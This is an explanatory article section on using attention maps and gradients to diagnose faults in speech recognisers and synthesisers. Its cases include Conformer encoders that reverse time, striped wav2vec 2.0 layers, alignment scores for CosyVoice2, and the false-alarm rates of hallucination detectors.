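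## Whether a map can show that a model is working or failing

Researchers also use attention maps to look for faults. *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) plotted a model's attention over a recording that contained the phrase "Michael colored" seven times. The first two repetitions lined up with the right sound, but from the third on, a second line ran parallel to the first because the model had begun to confuse one repetition with another. Whether maps can reliably reveal faults depends on how often a working model has a strange map and how often a failing model has an ordinary one.

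### A recogniser that reversed time

*The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2024) studies a speech recogniser whose encoder has 12 Conformer blocks and 60-millisecond frames, and whose recurrent decoder has a single cross-attention head. In many of the models, the bright path in the cross-attention map ran backwards through the recording. The decoder took the first word from the end of the encoder's output and the last word from the beginning, but still wrote the words in the right order.

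Either the decoder was attending to the wrong sound, or the encoder had moved information about the right sound to different frames. To find out which, the researchers averaged the self-attention scores over the eight heads of the tenth Conformer block. Frames near each end of the recording attended to the opposite end. Gradients confirmed that the reversal happened in this block. The ninth block's output still contained usable information in its original order, but after the tenth block only the reversed order was left.

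The residual connection should make reversing the order of the frames difficult, because it keeps each frame's own vector in place. But in the tenth block, on an example recording, the self-attention output had an average length of 60, against 23 for the vector on the residual path. If the two are at right angles, the residual vector, which carries the original order, contributes only about 13 percent of their combined squared length. The convolution and the second feed-forward network added vectors of length 13 and 15, too short to change much. Each Conformer block then normalises the sum, so no path carries the original vector past the block unchanged. Schmitt and colleagues expect reversal to be harder in transformers whose residual connections run unbroken from input to output.

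### How the reversal develops

Schmitt and colleagues compared maps from successive training epochs and describe four steps:

1. Every piece of text attends to the first few encoder frames. Padding and silence probably make these frames easy to find. Their content hardly matters yet, since forcing attention onto the centre frame gave almost the same training loss (6.30 against 6.29).
2. The decoder works mostly as a language model, guessing each piece of text from the ones before it. A rough summary of the recording improves the guesses slightly, so the first encoder frame learns to collect information from everywhere.
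3. Cross-attention discovers another position, which happens to lie near the end. The most useful thing to put there is the first piece of text, so self-attention brings the opening sound to that position.
4. For the next piece of text, the easiest position to find is the one beside it. The pieces that follow line up backwards from the end.

The maps alone would make this explanation plausible, but the researchers also intervened in training. When they made every frame attend only to itself during the first epoch, no reversal occurred and training went faster. Leaving out transcripts of more than 75 word pieces also prevented the reversal. So did fixing cross-attention on the centre frame for the first epoch, though the researchers want more experiments before relying on that result.

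Adding a CTC loss prevented the reversal every time. CTC needs the labels to appear in the same order as the frames, and a reversed encoder breaks that order. *Focus on the present* (2020) gives a related reason for combining CTC with attention, which is that CTC rules out large jumps and loops. Many recognisers are already trained with a CTC loss, which may be why nobody had reported the reversal before.

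Without any of these measures, 12 of 13 models with different random starting values reversed the recording, and two of those 12 also shuffled segments of it.

| Encoder | Added measure | Word error, harder development set | Word error, harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, best model | none | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Normal order | none | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Normal order | CTC loss | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Normal order | self-attention off in first epoch | 5.4% | 5.7% |

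A falling path in the map shows that the encoder has reversed time, but it is a poor guide to how much damage this has done. The best reversed model still mostly worked, making only one more error per hundred words than a normal one, but the worst had an error rate of 21.6 percent on the same development set.

### Why gradients recover the true order

A cross-attention map ends at the encoder's output, whereas a gradient can be followed back to the sound. For a piece of text $a_s$ and an input frame $x_t$, Schmitt and colleagues compute

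$$G_{s,t}=\log\left\lVert\nabla_{x_t}\log p(a_s\mid a_1,\dots,a_{s-1},x)\right\rVert_2 ,$$

which is high for frames that matter to that piece. If $h_u$ is the encoder's output at position $u$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p=\sum_{u}\left(\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{h_u}\log p .$$

The cross-attention map relates only to the last factor, the decoder's use of position $u$. The other factor indicates which sound reached that position. In an encoder that reverses five frames, position 5 contains the sound of frame 1. A word that depends on position 5 therefore has a high gradient at frame 1, where the speaker said it.

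The researchers turned these gradients into word boundaries and compared them with those of a conventional aligner. The average error was 56 milliseconds for a normal model, 72 for a reversed one, and 83 for a CTC model that used the same word pieces.

Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, tested the method on sixteen models against hand-marked boundaries. These are some of the average errors on TIMIT:

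| Model | Usual source of word times | Error from that source | Error from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastConformer, streaming | CTC probabilities | 357 ms | 127 ms |
| Emformer, streaming | transducer probabilities | 394 ms | 159 ms |
| Canary-Qwen | self-attention from text to sound | 131 ms | 90 ms |
| Whisper, large version | cross-attention | 42 ms | 55 ms |
| OWLS-1B | cross-attention | 35 ms | 153 ms |

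The gradients work best where the encoder has moved information in time. Streaming models tend to process more sound before they output a word. In the streaming FastConformer, gradients taken at the input place words 80 milliseconds too early on average, and gradients taken at the encoder's output place them 274 milliseconds too late. An attention map from one of the encoder's top layers would probably have the same delay, so its columns would correspond to earlier sound than their positions suggest.

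The result for OWLS-1B shows that gradients are not a general replacement for attention. Gradients also respond to silence, which Zeyer and colleagues correct for by using the loudness of the recording. For the large Whisper model, computing gradients takes more than 11 times as long as running the model. The attention results also benefited from hand-marked boundaries, which the researchers used to choose the eight best heads. When they took Whisper's gradients three-quarters of the way up the encoder instead of at the input, the error fell to 33 milliseconds, lower than with cross-attention.

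### Stripes that looked abnormal

Chen and Asgari (2021), in *Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization*, tried to use attention maps to find badly trained layers. They plotted the mean map of each layer of a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model for six recordings. The maps for layers 2 to 5 and layer 12 were diagonal, and the maps for layer 1 combined a diagonal with nearly even attention. The maps for layers 6 to 11 had vertical stripes as well as a diagonal, which Chen and Asgari call abnormal.

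They argue that a whole utterance is unlikely to depend on the same few moments. In BERT, a language model, stripes tend to fall on special symbols, but the input to wav2vec 2.0 contains none. They suspect that the stripes reflect overfitting. To test this, they trained new models from scratch in which some layers could attend only to the 30 nearest frames (0.6 seconds) on either side.

| Layers with local attention | Easier test set, no language model | Easier test set, language model | Harder test set, no language model | Harder test set, language model |
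|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.94% | 8.33% | 42.66% | 24.82% |
| 6 to 11 (striped) | 19.22% | 7.90% | 39.69% | 27.15% |
| 2 to 5 (diagonal) | 24.06% | 9.34% | 43.73% | 29.46% |
| 2 to 12 | 19.10% | 7.49% | 40.54% | 25.41% |

Restricting attention in the striped layers lowered word error on the easier test set by 4.7 points, and restricting it in layers 2 to 12 lowered it by 4.8. Restricting only the diagonal layers didn't help, which suggests that the maps correctly showed where a restriction would help. But with a language model, restricting the striped layers raised word error on the harder recordings, so distant attention in those layers seems to be useful for difficult speech.

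The diagnosis and the test also used models trained on different amounts of speech. The model with the stripes learned from 960 hours, while all the models in the table learned from 100, and the paper doesn't show whether the original model had stripes when trained on that smaller amount. A short window may simply help a model that has little training data. Some of the stripes could also be attention sinks, which can be harmless.

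### Scoring how well a synthesiser reads its text

It is easier to say what a correct map looks like in speech synthesis, because the speech has to cover every word once and in order. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* uses this to score heads in CosyVoice2, which sometimes skips or repeats text. Let $A$ be the part of a head's map that runs from $L_s$ speech tokens to $L_t$ text tokens. The method finds the path $P$ with the most attention, where each step either stays on the same text token or moves to the next one. The score is the share of attention on that path:

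$$\mathrm{OAS}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L_s}A[i,P_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{L_s}\sum_{j=1}^{L_t}A[i,j]} .$$

A perfect path scores 1. A map that spreads attention evenly over the text scores $1/L_t$, which is 0.1 for a text of ten tokens and 0.02 for one of fifty, so the score depends partly on text length. The score can also miss skipped text, because the path may start and end at any text token. If four speech tokens attend fully to text tokens 1, 1, 2 and 2 of a four-token text, the score is 1 even though no speech token attends to the second half.

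On 400 difficult sentences, the average alignment score of the five best heads had a correlation of 0.638 with word error. The paper prints no minus sign, but the correlation is presumably negative, since better alignment should mean fewer errors. The score accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in errors (0.638 squared is 0.41), which makes it useful for comparing models but not precise enough to judge a single sentence.

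The researchers then trained new versions of CosyVoice2:

| Version | Seed-TTS-Eval, hard text | Seed-TTS-Eval, common text | CV3-Eval, hard text | CV3-Eval, common text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Some heads may attend only to the text | 13.9% | 1.8% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| The same, with training for a high score | 11.5% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Trained to predict its place in the text | 10.0% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

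The last version does not constrain its attention. It learns to predict the current text token and how far through the text it is, using a path taken from the original model's best head as training labels. This was the most valuable use of the map.

Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, use alignment heads to detect errors in Qwen3-TTS while it is speaking. Their method tracks which text token gets the most attention at each step. It flags a skip if this position moves past a stretch of text too quickly, and a hallucination if it stops advancing for too long. The model then goes back to where the fault began and tries again with a temporary mask that keeps attention in order. On prompts of more than 1,500 words, the average word error fell from 16.6 to 2.9 percent, and the worst result from ten random seeds improved from 35.2 to 3.4 percent.

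### False alarms and misses

Few studies measure how often an attention map leads to a false alarm or a missed failure. The most thorough, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026), tests two language models that accept speech, Voxtral and Qwen2-Audio. One of its detectors measures the share of each head's attention that goes to the audio rather than to the text already generated, then combines the shares from about a thousand heads with a simple classifier.

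| Model | Material | Outputs flagged | Flags that are correct | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | political speeches | 3.0% | 68% | 61% |
| Qwen2-Audio | political speeches | 3.6% | 54% | 58% |
| Voxtral | telephone calls | 29.1% | 40% | 74% |
| Qwen2-Audio | telephone calls | 67.0% | 29% | 95% |
| Voxtral | speech translation | 1.8% | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen2-Audio | speech translation | 1.3% | 56% | 15% |

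The recognition detectors were trained on political speeches, and the one for Qwen2-Audio does far worse on telephone calls. By these figures, it wrongly flags about 60 percent of the calls without hallucinations. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words did better on the calls, with 45 percent of flags correct and 83 percent of hallucinations found. The attention features still ranked the calls fairly well, so much of the problem is the threshold, but setting a better one requires labelled calls. Detectors trained on recognition were almost useless for translation, where they flagged more than 80 percent of outputs.

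The labels are also imperfect. They came from an automatic rule that found only 44 percent of the real hallucinations in a sample checked by people. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real hallucinations, and the true number of misses is probably higher than the number counted.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for Whisper and gave its detector the decoder's vectors instead of the decoder's attention weights. On held-out recordings, the detector found 67 percent of the hallucinations, and 58 percent of its flags were correct. Hallucinations were much more common in this paper's data, so these results can't show whether vectors or maps make better detectors.

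### From an odd map to a fault

*NPUsper* provides some of the best evidence for this inference. For each new word, the system finds the frame where cross-attention has increased most since the previous word and the frame where it has decreased most. If the increase is earlier in the recording than the decrease, attention has moved backwards and the system stops producing text. In the first version of this rule, about three-quarters of the alarms were false. After the researchers smoothed the curves and ignored punctuation and word fragments, the share fell to 9.9 percent, which is consistent with 9 false alarms out of 91. The hallucination rate on 250 short, unpadded clips fell from 34.4 percent to zero.

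The alarm for backward movement may not account for all of the reduction in hallucinations. In a larger Whisper model, the same method cut hallucinations from 24 to 2 percent, although it detected backward movement in only about 5 percent of clips. The system also stops when attention reaches the end of the sound, which probably prevented many of the other hallucinations.

This rule fails for the reversed Conformer, where it would flag almost every word in its output, including those in correct transcripts. Backward movement is a good warning sign in Whisper because Whisper's encoder normally keeps sounds in order. A user has to confirm that each model's encoder does the same before relying on the rule.

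### From a fault to an odd map

Long skips and runaway speech seem to be visible in Qwen3-TTS's attention maps. Wang and colleagues found 146 runs in which the smaller version of the model skipped at least ten words or produced at least twenty wrong ones in a row. Their method corrected all of them, and it only intervenes after an alarm, so it must have raised one each time. They give no false-alarm rate, but on prompts under 500 words the error rates were the same with and without the method, so false alarms can't have done much harm there.

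Other faults are harder to see in an attention map. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked the audio language model Audio Flamingo 3 to describe 495 clips. The model attended to the audio about as much when it named sounds it had invented as when it named sounds that were there. In one clip, it correctly reported flowing water but invented a bleating goat. Each phrase had its own bright spots on the attention map, and the goat's looked normal. The error appeared only when the researchers compared the vectors at those spots with vectors from written descriptions, and found a match for the water but not for the goat.

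The ten positions that the model had attended to most when producing the word "goat" were then silenced. The new description mentioned neither a goat nor water, so both words had probably depended on the same stretch of sound.

### From a normal map to a correct output

An error is less likely when the attention map looks ordinary. By the automatic labels, about 3.4 percent of Voxtral's outputs for the political speeches were hallucinations. Among the outputs that the attention detector didn't flag, the rate works out to about 1.4 percent, which still leaves roughly 94 hallucinations in 7,080 sentences.

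A clean diagonal can also be misleading, because a sharp line shows only that the head is focused on one piece of text at each moment, which may be the wrong piece. Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, trained a speech synthesiser in which three of 336 heads follow the text closely. Further training with a CTC-style loss on those heads sharpened their maps, lowering the entropy during generation from 1.01 to 0.08. Yet the share of outputs flagged for skipped, repeated or invented words fell only from 29.75 to 28.61 percent. The automatic check finds nearly all such errors, but only about half of its flags are correct, so the true rates are lower.

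Even when the reading position is right, the model can say the word badly. After the repairs to Qwen3-TTS, about 3 percent of words were still wrong. Some of these may be mistakes by the recogniser that checked the speech.

### From a changed map to a changed cause

When training improves both the attention maps and the output, the change in attention may have caused the better output. CosyVoice2 provides some evidence for this, because the version trained for a high alignment score made fewer errors than one with the same restricted heads and no such training. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect more directly by changing attention during generation without changing the model's parameters. When they forced the alignment heads of their original synthesiser to move through the text in order, the share of flagged outputs fell from 29.75 to 22.24 percent, so disordered attention was responsible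 for some of the errors.

The researchers trained the original model on pairs of its own outputs, one better than the other, without a loss term on the attention maps. This halved the flagged outputs to 15.01 percent. But when they gave the original and retrained models the same correct speech, the maps of the alignment heads were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999 in the example they show.

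During free generation, the maps of the two models did differ, and the new model's followed the text more closely. This could easily be because the new model makes fewer errors. Each speech token depends on the ones before it, so after picking a wrong token, a model may attend to the wrong part of the text. Copying the new model's attention weights into the original while both generate the same sentence would show how much of the improvement the maps can explain.
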